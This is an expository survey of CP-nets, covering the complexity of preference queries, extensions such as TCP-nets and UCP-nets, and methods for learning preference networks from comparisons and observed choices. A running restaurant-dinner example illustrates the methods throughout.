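Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, settle the general case, which includes networks with cycles. They treat a table row as an action in a planning problem ("if the soup is vegetable, change white wine to red") and show that dominance queries are as hard as planning, which is PSPACE-complete. Problems in this class need only a moderate amount of memory but can take an enormous amount of time, and most computer scientists think the hardest of them are harder than anything in NP. Checking whether a cyclic network is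 coherent is just as hard. But cyclic networks can describe people like the diner who wants dish and wine to match. Goldsmith and colleagues note that no network without cycles can reproduce such preferences.

| Graph | Does the network entail the preference? | Is the ordering consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | Quadratic time | Quick test settles at least one direction |
| Polytree, limited number of parents | Polynomial time | Same quick test |
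| At most one directed path between any two variables | NP-complete | Same quick test |
| Any graph without cycles | At least as hard as NP-complete; exact class open in 2004 | Same quick test |
| Cycles allowed | PSPACE-complete | Quick test does not apply |

These are worst cases, and a good search can do much better on many networks. Laing knew of no CP-net in practical use by 2020, suggests that this may be partly because outcomes are hard to compare, and offers two remedies.

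Rank pruning is one way to shorten the search for a sequence of improving swaps between two outcomes. A program gives every outcome a number that rises with each improving swap. It then follows improving swaps from the supposedly worse outcome, looking for the better one. It can discard any outcome whose number is above the target's, because further improving swaps can only raise the number. It can discard more outcomes by adding the smallest rise that the remaining differences from the target would require, and checking whether the total exceeds the target's number. In Laing's example about aeroplane seats, the program has to explore onwards from only three of the 24 possible flights before it reaches the target.

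Laing tested rank pruning on randomly generated networks, with up to 19 two-valued variables or up to ten variables of as many as five values. Each size was tested on 100 networks, with ten random pairs of outcomes per network. Rank pruning was much faster than either of two older methods, and its running time grew more slowly as the networks got larger. The fastest combination was rank pruning with suffix fixing, an older rule from Boutilier and colleagues. Under that rule, once the variables at the end of the parents-first list match the target, the program never changes them again. When the other older method was added too, the program visited slightly fewer outcomes but ran more slowly, because checking the extra condition took more time than it saved.

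Laing's other remedy is to shrink the problem before the search begins. The program removes variables that don't matter to the question and separates unconnected parts of the network, much as we separated the place from the dish and wine. In Laing's experiments, this also saved significant time and outperformed the earlier way of simplifying a network. It can be combined with pruning. But random networks may not resemble real people's, so the savings in practice could be larger or smaller.

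### What an unranked pair may mean

The finished network does not contain enough information to rank fish-red-indoors against meat-red-terrace. The diner may be indifferent, may be torn between the better dish and the better table, or may have a firm preference that nobody has asked about. The last is quite likely after an interview about single rows, because each row compares values of one variable and these dinners differ in two.

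So it makes sense to ask the diner. If they say "I don't mind", the questioner can offer a free coffee with one of the dinners. A diner who values the two dinners equally should then choose the one with the coffee. A diner who is torn may well stay torn, because a coffee doesn't help them weigh fish against the terrace.

A tie between fish-red-indoors and meat-red-terrace would settle three of the other five undecided pairs, whereas a conflict would settle none. If the diner likes the two dinners equally, they must prefer fish-white-indoors to meat-red-terrace, because they prefer it to fish-red-indoors. They must also prefer both indoor fish dinners to meat-white-terrace, because they prefer meat-red-terrace to meat-white-terrace. The diner will order one of the dinners whether it is a tie or a conflict, so the questioner has to ask which it is.

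Whether the questioner needs to ask anything more depends on what the network is for. The forward sweep needs no further information, and a list of products can follow any order consistent with the network. Further questions are worthwhile when two incomparable outcomes are the best on offer, as when there is no white wine on the terrace. Asking about those two is often simplest, but if the same sort of trade-off keeps coming up, asking for a more general statement may save time.

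### Asking which variable matters more

A CP-net cannot express that one variable matters more than another, as in "The dish matters more to me than the table." *On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance* (Brafman, Domshlak and Shimony, 2011) extends CP-nets to TCP-nets (tradeoffs-enhanced CP-nets), which can. One variable is more important than another if, with all remaining variables equal, the person prefers a better value of the first whatever happens to the second. Importance can also be conditional. A traveller might care more about the length of the journey than about the airline if they have to give a talk the next day, and more about the airline otherwise.

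An extra kind of arrow in the graph points from the more important variable to the less important one. If their relative importance depends on circumstances, an undirected line joins them instead, and a table lists which variable takes priority in each case.

Our diner can settle four of the six undecided pairs by saying that the dish matters more than the table. Fish-red-indoors is then better than meat-red-terrace, for instance. The other two pairs set the wine against the table and remain open. The opposite statement, that the table matters more than the dish, is much stronger. It settles all six pairs, because it implies that the worst dinner on the terrace, meat-white-terrace, is better than the best one indoors, fish-white-indoors. A diner who likes sitting outside may not have meant to say that much.

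The main risk with importance statements is that they can commit people to more than they intend. Brafman and colleagues use a strict notion of importance, in which any improvement in the more important variable outweighs any loss in the other. A traveller who says that journey length matters more than the airline is therefore committed to taking the worst airline on the list for the smallest recorded saving in time. The questioner should give an example like this before writing the statement down.

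Importance statements also require more questions. Ten variables form 45 pairs, and a conditional importance table needs a row for each combination of the values it depends on. The answers can now contradict each other. Suppose our diner says that the table matters more than the dish and that the wine matters more than the table. The first statement puts meat-white-terrace above fish-white-indoors. The second puts fish-white-indoors above fish-red-terrace, which the original network ranks above meat-white-terrace. Each statement sounds reasonable, but no ranking fits both of them and the original four rows.

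Laing describes a more flexible approach that Nic Wilson proposed in 2004, called conditional preference theories. Instead of requiring everything else to be equal, a statement can specify which other variables may differ. Suppose the menu has sole and mackerel instead of just fish. A diner could say "I'd rather have sole than meat, even if it means sitting indoors", and make no such sacrifice for mackerel. A single importance statement can't express this, because it applies to every choice of dish. Wilson's theories can represent every CP-net and every TCP-net. But they have no graph to read back to the person, who also has to decide what may vary in each statement.

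### Asking how much it matters

Some trade-offs are a matter of degree. Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman (2013), in *UCP-Networks*, replace the ranking in each table row with numbers, and add up the numbers to get the utility of an outcome. Suppose our diner gives these:

| Variable | When | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Dish | always | fish 5, meat 0 |
| Wine | the dish is fish | white 3, red 0 |
| Wine | the dish is meat | red 2, white 0 |
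| Place | always | terrace 4, indoors 0 |

Fish-red-indoors scores 5 + 0 + 0 = 5, and meat-red-terrace scores 0 + 2 + 4 = 6, so the diner prefers the second. But fish-white-indoors scores 8, and meat-white-terrace scores only 4. The terrace makes up for the worse dish only when the wine is red. The eight dinners all have different scores, so every pair is ranked, and comparing two dinners takes a few additions instead of a search.

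The numbers can't be just anything, because they must respect the priority of parents over children. For each wine *w*, they must satisfy

*f*(fish) − *f*(meat) ≥ *f*(*w*, meat) − *f*(*w*, fish),

where *f* is the number in the relevant table. Changing fish to meat raises the score for red wine from 0 to 2, so fish must be worth at least 2 more than meat. If fish were worth only 1, fish with red would score 1 and meat with red would score 2, which contradicts the dish row. As long as the numbers pass this test for every parent, the forward sweep still finds the best outcome. A diner who just wants dish and wine to match can't meet the condition, unless we merge the two variables into one.

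Utilities also help when the results of a choice are uncertain. In the earlier choice between two restaurants with terrace tables, one is certain to serve fish with red, which scores 9. The other depends on the boat, and scores 12 if the boat came in and 4 if it didn't. If the probability that the boat came in is *p*, the second restaurant is better when 12*p* + 4(1 − *p*) > 9, which means *p* > 5/8.

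However, collecting these numbers sacrifices one of the main attractions of a CP-net, which is that nobody has to supply any. The diner must score the variables against each other, judging how much of one advantage they would give up for another, because the 4 for the terrace is only meaningful in relation to the 5 for fish. If the numbers are to guide choices between lotteries, they must also reflect the diner's attitude to risk. Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman reduce the burden by asking questions while searching for a good option, so the questions can stop once the program finds a choice close to the best.

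### Which dependencies make sense

These methods all take the person's dependencies as given. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, argues that people's knowledge of causes should often restrict which dependencies they have. For example, the value of taking a headache pill depends on whether one has a headache, because one believes that the pill relieves headaches. Someone who learns that the pill has no effect should stop treating its value as dependent on having a headache.

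Vassend's principle is about numerical utilities. It defines the value that *x* adds once *y* is given as *u*(*x* | *y*) = *u*(*x*, *y*) − *u*(*y*). Suppose a doctor is considering an antibiotic, *A*, whose direct effects are symptom relief, *S*, and possibly an adverse reaction, *E*. The patient may have a risk factor, *R*, that also contributes to the adverse reaction. The principle implies that

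*u*(*A* | *S*, *E*, *R*) = *u*(*A* | *S*, *E*).

Once we hold fixed whether the patient gets relief and whether they have a reaction, the risk factor makes no difference to the value of giving the antibiotic. It can reasonably matter if we don't hold the reaction fixed, but if research shows that the risk factor doesn't cause the reaction, the value of giving the antibiotic should no longer depend on it.

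The principle applies only if the causal graph includes every shared effect of its variables. Someone may treat orange juice and a medicine as unrelated until they learn that taking them together causes a nasty side effect, which then has to go into the graph. Our dinner network similarly leaves out the taste of the meal, which dish and wine both affect. The lack of a causal arrow from fish to white wine is therefore no reason to remove the preference arrow between them.

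Vassend presents the principle as a complement to preference graphs such as CP-nets, because it concerns the dependencies people ought to have, whereas a CP-net records the ones they do have. The principle also leaves out considerations that don't belong in a causal graph, such as whether a moral theory is true. If a dependency has no apparent causal basis, an interviewer has reason to ask the person about it, and perhaps to look for a missing variable. If the person still has the preference after thinking it over, it belongs in the network.

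## Learning the network from comparisons between two outcomes

An interviewer asks the diner to name each variable's parents, but the diner may not be able to. Allen, Siler and Goldsmith (2017), in *Learning Tree-Structured CP-nets with Local Search*, point out that people often seem to know what they want when they see the alternatives, even if they can't explain their reasoning. So it may be better to show the diner two complete dinners at a time, ask which they prefer, and let a program work out the arrows as well as the tables. The number of comparisons the program needs depends a lot on whether it can choose them.

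### Asking about pairs and asking about networks

In *Learning Conditional Preference Networks* (2010), Frédéric Koriche and Bruno Zanuttini presented an algorithm that chooses its own comparisons. It uses two kinds of question taken from Dana Angluin's work on machine learning in the 1980s.

In a membership query, the learner names two outcomes and asks whether the person prefers the first to the second. A "no" could mean that the person prefers the second outcome or has no preference. If the tables can have blanks, the learner has to ask again with the outcomes reversed to find out which.

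In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole network and asks the person whether it is right. If it isn't, the person must supply a counterexample, a pair of outcomes that the network gets wrong.

Hardly anyone could answer an equivalence query directly, so Koriche and Zanuttini suggest two substitutes. The program can search a stored list of the person's comparisons for one that contradicts the network, or it can use the network to predict what the person will do and treat each mistake as a counterexample. Neither substitute can confirm that a network is right, since the list or the person's behaviour may never involve the part that is wrong. Alanazi and colleagues also object that a shop tries to guess which product a customer likes best, not which of two arbitrary products the customer prefers. They know of no realistic application in which a customer's reactions would replace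 equivalence queries.

### Koriche and Zanuttini's algorithm

The algorithm starts with an empty network and asks an equivalence query. Whenever a network without cycles is wrong, it is wrong about at least one swap, so the algorithm expects every counterexample to be a swap. It then proceeds as follows:

1. If the person has a preference that the network lacks, the algorithm adds a row for it, using the values that the variable's known parents have in the counterexample. It stores the counterexample as evidence for the row.
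2. If an existing row contradicts the counterexample, that variable must have a parent that is missing from the network. The algorithm now has two contexts in which the person's preference differs, one from the counterexample and one from the evidence stored with the row. It uses membership queries to find a parent among the variables that differ between them.
3. The algorithm adds this parent to the variable's table. It extends each old row with the value that the new parent had in the evidence for that row, and asks another equivalence query.

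Koriche and Zanuttini illustrate this with a robot that lays out evening clothes for its owner, Susan. Like the person in the earlier example, she prefers a red shirt when her jacket and trousers match and a white one otherwise, but the robot doesn't know this yet. One evening the white trousers are dirty, so the robot lays out a black jacket, black trousers and a white shirt. Susan changes the shirt to red, and the robot adds the row red ≻ white. Before the next event the black trousers are dirty, so the robot lays out a red shirt with the black jacket and white trousers, and Susan changes the shirt to white. The next morning the robot asks two membership queries and finds that the trousers are a parent of the shirt. It will need another counterexample to discover that the jacket matters too.

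The story conveniently assumes that Susan is always in a hurry and so changes at most one item. The robot takes that change to be an improvement with everything else held equal. If she had changed her shirt because of a stain, the robot would have recorded a preference she doesn't have.

Each counterexample leads to at least one new row or arrow. A network with *r* rows and *e* arrows therefore takes at most *r* + *e* + 1 equivalence queries, including the last one, which the person answers "yes". Finding the parents takes at most *e*⌈log₂ *n*⌉ membership queries, where *n* is the number of variables and the brackets mean rounding up. Ten two-valued variables with at most two parents each have at most 35 rows and 17 arrows, so learning the network takes at most 53 equivalence queries and 68 membership queries.

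Because of the logarithm, the algorithm can handle many irrelevant variables. Koriche and Zanuttini note that recommender systems often describe products with thousands of variables, few of which affect any one customer's preferences. Doubling the number of variables by adding irrelevant ones requires only one more membership query for each arrow.

### How to search for a parent

The search works by halving, like the one an interviewer can use when a sampled answer contradicts a row. Suppose our diner now has ten variables, the wine and nine others. They prefer white in one context and red in another that differs in all nine other variables. At least one of the nine must be a parent of the wine, and finding one by changing them one at a time could take eight questions.

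Instead, the learner starts from the first context and switches about half of the remaining candidates at a time. In this case the parent is the dish:

| Question | Variables set to their values in the second context | Preferred wine | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | place, starter, dessert, hour | white | music, company, bread, dish, coffee |
| 2 | the same four, plus music and company | white | bread, dish, coffee |
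| 3 | the same six, plus bread | white | dish, coffee |
| 4 | the same seven, plus dish | red | dish |

At every stage the learner has two contexts that get different answers and differ only in the remaining candidates. After question 3, for example, the diner prefers white with seven variables changed and red with all nine changed. When the contexts differ in only one variable, that variable must be a parent. The first question reduces nine candidates to at most five, and the next three reduce them to at most three, then two, then one, so four questions are always enough. For 1,000 candidates, ten are enough.

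If the wine has several parents, each search finds one of them. The method also requires every answer to be correct. If the diner mistakenly answers red to question 1, the learner will search among the place, starter, dessert and hour and conclude that the preferred wine depends on the hour.

### Why counterexamples are not enough

Koriche and Zanuttini prove that, in general, a program can't learn the network from its mistakes without also asking questions, even if all the counterexamples are swaps.

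A person has preferences over outcomes described by 1,024 yes-or-no variables, one of which is whether the wine is red. They prefer red if ten particular other variables are all "yes", and white otherwise. There are about 3 × 10²³ ways to choose those ten. If the learner guesses one group of ten, the person can truthfully reply that they still prefer white in a context where those ten variables are "yes" and all the others are "no". This counterexample rules out only that group. The learner could choose its network more cleverly, but Koriche and Zanuttini show that, with enough variables, any network of reasonable size has some counterexample that leaves almost every group possible.

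With membership queries, the same preferences are easy to learn. The person prefers red when everything is "yes" and white when everything is "no", so the learner can search between those contexts. Finding each of the ten parents takes at most ten questions, for a total of at most a hundred.

The proof assumes that the person gives the least helpful counterexamples available, and it lets the number of parents grow with the number of variables. Real customers aren't trying to obstruct the program and may have simpler preferences, so learning from mistakes could work well in practice, though without a guarantee.

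For trees, where each variable has at most one parent, Koriche and Zanuttini have an algorithm that accepts counterexamples of any kind. Suppose the robot offers Susan a list of flights, starting with a night flight in economy class, and she books a day flight in business class that is otherwise the same. She prefers business class only on night flights, where she wants to sleep. On day flights she would rather sit in economy, but she likes flying by day enough to accept business class, so her booking doesn't show that she prefers business class in general.

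The algorithm avoids this mistake by asking about swaps. It compares the two classes in two opposite contexts, which takes four membership queries because it asks each question in both directions. The answers show that the preferred class has a parent, and three more queries identify that parent as the time of the flight. Another seven show that the preferred time depends on the day of departure. The algorithm therefore asks 14 questions to resolve one ambiguous counterexample, but the resulting tables are correct.

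### Membership queries alone

Alanazi and colleagues use no equivalence queries. They ask only about swaps, partly because these questions are easier to answer than ones that involve trade-offs.

For trees with two-valued variables, their learner asks about each variable twice, switching the values of all the other variables between the two questions. If the answers agree, the variable has no parent, since changing its only parent would have changed the preference. If they differ, the learner finds the parent by binary search. Ten variables take at most 56 questions, with 20 for the initial pairs and four for each of up to nine searches.

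When variables can have more parents, two opposite contexts may not be enough. The learner needs contexts in which every group of *k* other variables takes every combination of values, where *k* is the largest number of parents allowed. Suppose the wine can have up to two parents, and the other variables are the dish, the place and the starter. Four of the eight contexts are enough:

| Dish | Place | Starter |
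|---|---|---|
| fish | terrace | soup |
| meat | terrace | salad |
| fish | indoors | salad |
| meat | indoors | soup |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of their values. If the diner chooses the same wine in all four contexts, wine has no parents. Our diner answers white, red, white and red. The first two contexts differ in both the dish and the starter, so the learner asks about meat on the terrace with soup, which differs from the first context only in the dish. The diner says red, so the dish is a parent. The learner then groups the contexts by dish. The answers agree within each group, so wine has no other parents, and the learner has the whole wine table after five questions.

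With nine other variables and at most two parents, six contexts are enough instead of 512. Ten variables therefore take 60 questions plus up to 68 for the searches, or up to 128 in total. The interview needed at most 45 because the person named the parents. Finding the dependencies without relying on people to identify them can therefore nearly triple the number of questions.

Alanazi and colleagues prove that this is close to the best possible, using a measure called the teaching dimension. It is the number of comparisons that a teacher who knows the network needs to rule out every alternative, for the hardest network. A learner who doesn't know the network can't guarantee to finish with fewer questions. For ten two-valued variables, the teaching dimension is 20 for trees and at least 60 when each variable can have up to two parents.

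With no limit on parents, the teaching dimension for ten variables is 5,120, the number of swaps. The hardest case is someone whose preference on each variable doesn't depend on the others, because ruling out every exception requires asking about every swap. A teacher would need only 1,023 comparisons to convey the network of someone with as many dependencies as possible.

The limit on parents is therefore an assumption about the person, and the learner's conclusions depend heavily on it. If the diner prefers white except with fish and salad on the terrace, their preferred wine depends on three variables. None of the four contexts in the table has that combination, so the learner would record that the diner always prefers white.

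Doing without equivalence queries also has a drawback, because the learner may need more queries. If the person has no preferences, one equivalence query about the empty network can establish this, but a learner that uses only membership queries has to ask about every variable.

The lower bound for learners that use both kinds of query is looser, at 0.415 times the VC dimension. That measure of variety was at least 35 for ten variables with up to two parents, so these learners need at least 15 queries, while Koriche and Zanuttini's algorithm could need 121. Koriche and Zanuttini calculated a smaller gap, but Alanazi and colleagues found a mistake in their bound on the VC dimension. The mistake matters when variables can have many parents.

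### Settling for an approximation

Guerin and colleagues' program doesn't try to recover the exact network. After its general questions about each variable, it asks about random pairs of outcomes that may differ in many variables. Guerin and colleagues think these comparisons are closer to the decisions people really face. The customer can also say they have no preference.

For each variable, the program first checks whether a table without parents fits all the answers so far. If not, it tries one parent, then two, and so on up to a limit. It turns each check into a 2-SAT problem, a list of conditions of the form "this or that must hold", which a computer can solve quickly. The program accepts a table when it fits a set number of relevant comparisons, called the confidence threshold. If it finds no suitable parents, it keeps the general preference the customer gave at the start.

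Guerin and colleagues tested the program on randomly generated networks that stood in for customers, with up to five parents per variable and 30 trials for each setting. They then took pairs of outcomes that the original network could rank, and checked whether the learned network ranked them the same way, the opposite way or not at all. These are the results for networks with about as many arrows as variables:

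| Variables | Threshold | Same | Opposite | Not ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 94% | 4% | 2% |
| 6 | 20 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| 10 | 10 | 65% | 2% | 33% |
| 10 | 20 | 53% | 1% | 46% |
| 12 | 10 | 65% | 2% | 34% |
| 12 | 20 | 42% | 1% | 58% |

The learned networks rarely contradicted the originals, but the larger ones left many pairs unranked. With ten or twelve variables, demanding more evidence made the results worse. Guerin and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the program matches its particular sample of answers too closely.

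These simulated customers never made mistakes, and each had preferences that a CP-net could represent exactly. They also said "no preference" too often, because the simulation saved time by answering with a version of the quick ordering test, which misses some entailed preferences. The program might therefore recover a network better or worse from real people's answers.

### Comparisons collected beforehand

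A program that learns from old records must use whatever comparisons they contain, including ambiguous ones such as fish-red-terrace over meat-white-indoors. How the program explains one record limits how it can explain the others, and the number of combinations of explanations grows very quickly as records are added.

As Alanazi and colleagues report, Dimopoulos, Michael and Athienitou proved in 2009 that it is NP-hard (at least as hard as any NP-complete problem) to find a network without cycles that fits a set of comparisons, even if each variable has at most two parents and the outcomes in each pair differ in at most two variables.

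The same paper also gives a guarantee for its algorithm on "transparently entailed" comparisons, which include all swaps. If the stored comparisons are correct and drawn at random from some source, then with enough of them the algorithm will very probably find a network that predicts nearly all further comparisons from that source. Its running time grows roughly as *n*^*k*, where *k* is the maximum number of parents.

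The number of comparisons required is proportional to

(*d* + ln(1/*δ*)) / *ε*,

where *d* is the VC dimension, *ε* is the acceptable proportion of wrong predictions, and *δ* is the acceptable chance of doing worse than that. For ten variables with up to two parents, *d* is at least 35. If *ε* and *δ* are both 5%, the formula gives about 760, to be multiplied by a constant that depends on the details. A learner that chooses its questions needs at most 128 and gets the network exactly right, provided that the answers are correct and the limit on parents holds.

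The guarantee also applies only to comparisons from the same source as the records. If all the records come from dinners on the terrace, the network may predict preferences there very well and be wrong about preferences indoors.

For trees with two-valued variables, it is easier to work from old records. Allen and colleagues show that the 2009 algorithm will always find a tree that entails all the comparisons, if there is one, and in polynomial time. But a network can fit a comparison without entailing it. Lang and Mengin studied this question for separable preferences, where no variable has a parent, and distinguished three kinds of fit:

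- The network entails every comparison.
- Some ranking satisfies the network and all the comparisons together.
- Each comparison is consistent with the network when taken by itself.

Suppose the diner prefers fish-white-indoors to fish-red-terrace, and also prefers fish-red-terrace to fish-red-indoors. No separable network entails both preferences, because it would have to rank indoors above the terrace to entail the first and the terrace above indoors to entail the second. But a network with white ≻ red and terrace ≻ indoors fits both comparisons in a weaker sense, because a single ranking can satisfy the network and both comparisons if the diner cares more about the wine than about the place.

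The weakest kind of fit allows even cyclic preferences. Someone might prefer fish-red-indoors to meat-white-indoors, meat-white-indoors to meat-red-terrace, and meat-red-terrace to fish-red-indoors. Each comparison on its own is consistent with our dinner network without the arrow, where fish, white and terrace are preferred, but no ranking can satisfy all three comparisons.

Requiring the network to entail every comparison may therefore be too strict, since people make trade-offs that a CP-net doesn't record. But the more lenient standards make the problem harder. Lang and Mengin showed that a program can find, in polynomial time, a separable network that entails all the comparisons. They also showed that finding one that meets either of the more lenient standards is NP-hard, even though a separable network has no arrows to find.

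### Allowing for wrong answers

All these guarantees assume that people make no mistakes. Methods that allow for mistakes use other choice rules, with quite different assumptions about when people make mistakes.

Alanazi and colleagues consider people who answer certain questions wrongly or with "I don't know", and who would give the same answer if asked again. Since repeating a question doesn't help, the learner asks it in neighbouring contexts, each of which differs from the original in one variable, and takes the majority answer. With ten variables there are nine neighbouring contexts. If the wine has at most two parents, the correct answer can differ from the original in at most two of the nine.

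This works as long as the errors are well spread out. For ten variables and up to two parents, the theorem allows four "I don't know" answers in any such group of nine, but only one wrong answer. Two wrong answers would still leave a correct majority, so this limit is a little stricter than necessary. When answers may be wrong, the learner has to check every one, which can raise the number of questions from 128 to 1,152. If the errors are concentrated in one place, no method can help. For example, a row with two parents covers 128 swaps, and if the person won't answer any of those questions, their answers contain no information about the row.

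Allen and colleagues assume that errors are random. Their program searches for the tree that best fits a stored set of comparisons, even if no tree fits them all. A tree gains one point for each comparison it entails, loses one for each comparison whose opposite it entails, and gets zero for each pair it leaves incomparable. The tree's score is its average over all the comparisons. For ten two-valued variables there are about 2.4 trillion trees with their tables, so the program can't try them all.

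The program writes each tree as a list of numbers. One number per variable is enough for the tables, because a variable with at most one parent has only two possible tables, and *n* − 1 further numbers encode the arrows. Changing one number in the list gives a neighbouring network, and a ten-variable network has 100 neighbours. The program starts with a random tree. At each step it usually moves to the neighbour with the highest score, but 30% of the time it moves to a random neighbour, which helps it escape local optima. After three attempts to climb without an improvement, it restarts from another random tree. It tries ten starting points in all and keeps the best network it finds.

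In the experiments, Allen and colleagues generated random trees with 10, 15 or 20 variables and drew 100 comparisons from each. They reversed each correct comparison with a probability of 4%, 8% or 16%. They also included some incomparable pairs and chose the preferred outcome at random, as if the person had picked arbitrarily. They ran ten trials for each combination of size and error rate.

In every setting, the learned networks on average entailed at least 75% as many of the comparisons as the original networks did, and they were usually consistent with more of them than the originals were. But some of the comparisons were wrong, so a learned network that fits them better than the original does has probably fitted some of the errors. A network can also be consistent with many comparisons just by leaving many pairs incomparable. The experiment measured fit to the same 100 comparisons that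 the program had learned from, so it doesn't show how well the networks would predict new ones.

Liu and colleagues address the more general problem of using inconsistent comparisons to learn networks that needn't be trees. Their method builds the whole graph of outcomes, with a link for each swap, and derives the network from it. This preserves more of the evidence than a search through trees, but with twenty two-valued variables the graph has about ten million links.

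Other researchers have used statistical hypothesis tests on noisy comparisons. If the diner chooses white over red in 15 out of 20 comparisons, a test can show that this would be unlikely if they were choosing at random. But the test can't distinguish a preference from a consistent bias. A diner who picks whichever wine appears first will seem to prefer white if the program always lists white first.

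Labernia and colleagues instead treat any difference between an individual's preference and the group's as noise. Their program observes swaps from many users and learns one network for the whole group, updating it as the observations arrive. Alanazi and colleagues report that Labernia's team proved that the program comes close to the group's network and tested it with random noise. If 60 diners want white wine with fish and 40 want red, the network should rank white above red. The 40 haven't made a mistake, and choosing their wine from the network would give them the wrong one. The method therefore suits decisions for the whole group, such as which wine to stock, better than decisions for one member.

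### Choosing a method

If the person is willing to answer questions, asking about swaps is usually best because the answers need the least interpretation. Limiting the number of parents each variable can have reduces the number of questions, but a few extra comparisons in random contexts are worth making to check that limit. The first step with old records is to find out how the errors arose, because a method that allows for random errors will not correct systematic ones.

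| Available data | Graph | Method | Errors allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about chosen swaps, and corrections when the network is wrong | No cycles, any number of parents | Koriche and Zanuttini | None |
| Answers about chosen swaps | Trees, or no cycles and a known limit on parents | Alanazi and colleagues | None in the basic version; a few well-spread errors with majority voting |
| General preferences and answers about random pairs | No cycles, limited number of parents; result is approximate | Guerin and colleagues | None, but the person can say "no preference" |
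| Stored swaps | No cycles, limited number of parents | Dimopoulos, Michael and Athienitou | None |
| Stored comparisons of any kind | Trees | Allen and colleagues | Random reversals |
| Stored comparisons of any kind, few variables | Not restricted to trees | Liu and colleagues | Inconsistent comparisons |
| A stream of swaps from many users | One network for the group | Labernia and colleagues | Individual differences from the group |

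## Learning the network from observed choices

Companies hold plenty of data about what people like, but most of their records list what someone bought, watched or ordered, and few are comparisons. As Laing points out, an online customer usually has far more than two options. The record may contain only the one they chose.

Learning from such records requires no questions, and it works even on people who would rather hide their preferences, such as a rival bidder at an auction. But a choice is weaker evidence than an answer to a direct comparison. When a questioner asks whether the diner would rather have white or red with fish, the diner knows that both are possible, that the two dinners are otherwise the same, and that the question is about what they like. When the diner orders fish with white, the observer has to assume that red was also possible, that the dinners were otherwise the same,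 and that the order reflects what the diner likes.

The observer can't choose which pairs of outcomes to look at. A diner who prefers fish and always takes the best dinner on offer never orders meat when fish is available, so the observer may see a thousand orders without learning which wine the diner prefers with meat.

### What the observer has to assume

Suppose the diner orders fish with red wine. To conclude that they prefer red with fish, an observer needs all of these assumptions:

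- The observer knows the menu. A list of what the restaurant normally serves isn't enough, because the white may have run out that evening.
- The diner sees the options in terms of the same variables. The observer may have listed dish, wine and place while the diner was choosing by price. Laing warns that if a variable's parent is missing from the data, a learner may also fail to find its other parents.
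- The observer knows what the diner believed about the results. Perhaps the diner thought, wrongly, that the house white was sweet.
- The diner's preferences stay the same for as long as the record runs. If they developed a taste for red in June, a year of orders mixes two sets of preferences. Laing suggests using only recent choices when this is likely.
- A stated choice rule holds. The diner may have ordered red by mistake, or because the waiter mentioned it first.

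A preference for red is therefore only one of several explanations that could have produced the same order. A questioner can deal with most of these problems by describing both dinners fully and asking everything in one sitting. Someone working from old records has to find out what happened or guess, and the guesses matter because people do violate these assumptions.

### Revealed preference and its critics

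In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer demand on what people choose, with no mention of utility, because he hoped to do without unobservable quantities. His central condition is now called the weak axiom of revealed preference. For someone who takes one option from each menu, it requires that if they ever choose *x* when *y* is available, they never choose *y* when *x* is available. A diner violates it by choosing fish-red-terrace one evening and fish-white-indoors another, if both dinners were available both evenings.

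If someone's choices from every pair and every triple of options satisfy the axiom, a single ranking explains them all. Checking this for eight dinners would take 28 pairs and 56 triples, or 84 menus in all. No restaurant will offer a diner that many, so in practice an observer sees a few choices and assumes that the unseen ones would also satisfy the axiom.

Critics object that choices depend on more than preferences. Amartya Sen, in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), describes someone who would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea rather than go home, but would go home if the host also offered cocaine. These choices violate the weak axiom but are perfectly sensible, because the extra option changes the person's beliefs about the host without changing their tastes. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues more generally that choices come from preferences and beliefs together, so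 they can't reveal preferences until we know the beliefs. Our diner who gambled on the fishing boat and ended up with meat and white wine is an example.

One reply is to describe the options in more detail. Tea with a host who offers cocaine is a different option from tea with a host who doesn't, so the person hasn't reversed any choice. This defends the axiom only if we know how the person sees the options, because an observer who can redescribe them after every apparent violation will never find a real one.

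A more constructive reply draws on Leonard Savage's work of the 1950s, which shows how choices among bets can reveal beliefs and utilities together. We could ask the diner to choose between a free dessert if the boat came in and a free dessert if a coin lands heads. If they pick the boat, they presumably think the chance that it came in is above 50%. Further bets would narrow down the probability, and we could then infer something about how much they value each dinner from their choice of restaurant. This works only if the diner wants dessert equally whether or not there is fish, and old records seldom contain such bets.

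Other economists accept the gap between choice and psychology but deny that it matters. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argue in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008) that economics is about choices, so "preference" need only summarise a pattern in them. Laing holds a similar view for practical reasons. If someone prefers the more expensive of two sandwiches but buys the cheaper one most days, Laing is content to model the cheaper one as preferred, because the model is usually meant to predict what people will pick.

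That is fine for a shop deciding how many sandwiches to stock. It works much less well for a program that chooses on someone's behalf, since the program may face different prices or know more than the person did. If it inferred from the gamble on the boat that the diner prefers meat with white wine, it would order that dinner even when it could be certain of getting fish. For this purpose the critics seem right, and an observer who wants a CP-net of preferences over outcomes also needs to know the person's beliefs.

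### What one choice says under four rules

Suppose the observer does know the menu and the beliefs. The diner chooses fish-red-indoors when the only alternative is meat-red-terrace. Our network leaves these two dinners incomparable.

The simplest choice rule is that people take the best option. Under this rule, the diner prefers fish-red-indoors to meat-red-terrace. The learner could require the network to entail every observed preference. There must then be a flipping sequence from meat-red-terrace to fish-red-indoors. At some step the place must change from terrace to indoors, so some row must rank indoors above the terrace. But our diner always prefers the terrace, all else being equal.

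More data won't necessarily correct this. If the learner is also told that the diner prefers fish with red on the terrace to the same meal indoors, it can still fit both facts by adding a false arrow from dish to place and a false row in which the diner prefers to eat meat indoors. The sequence then runs from meat-red-terrace to meat-red-indoors to fish-red-indoors.

The other possibility is to require only that the choice be consistent with the network. It already is, so no row changes. This is the better policy here, although the network's tables then don't record the information in the choice. Only 4 of the 14 rankings that fit our diner's four rows put fish-red-indoors above meat-red-terrace. They are the same 4 that fit the statement "the dish matters more to me than the table", which a CP-net can't record.

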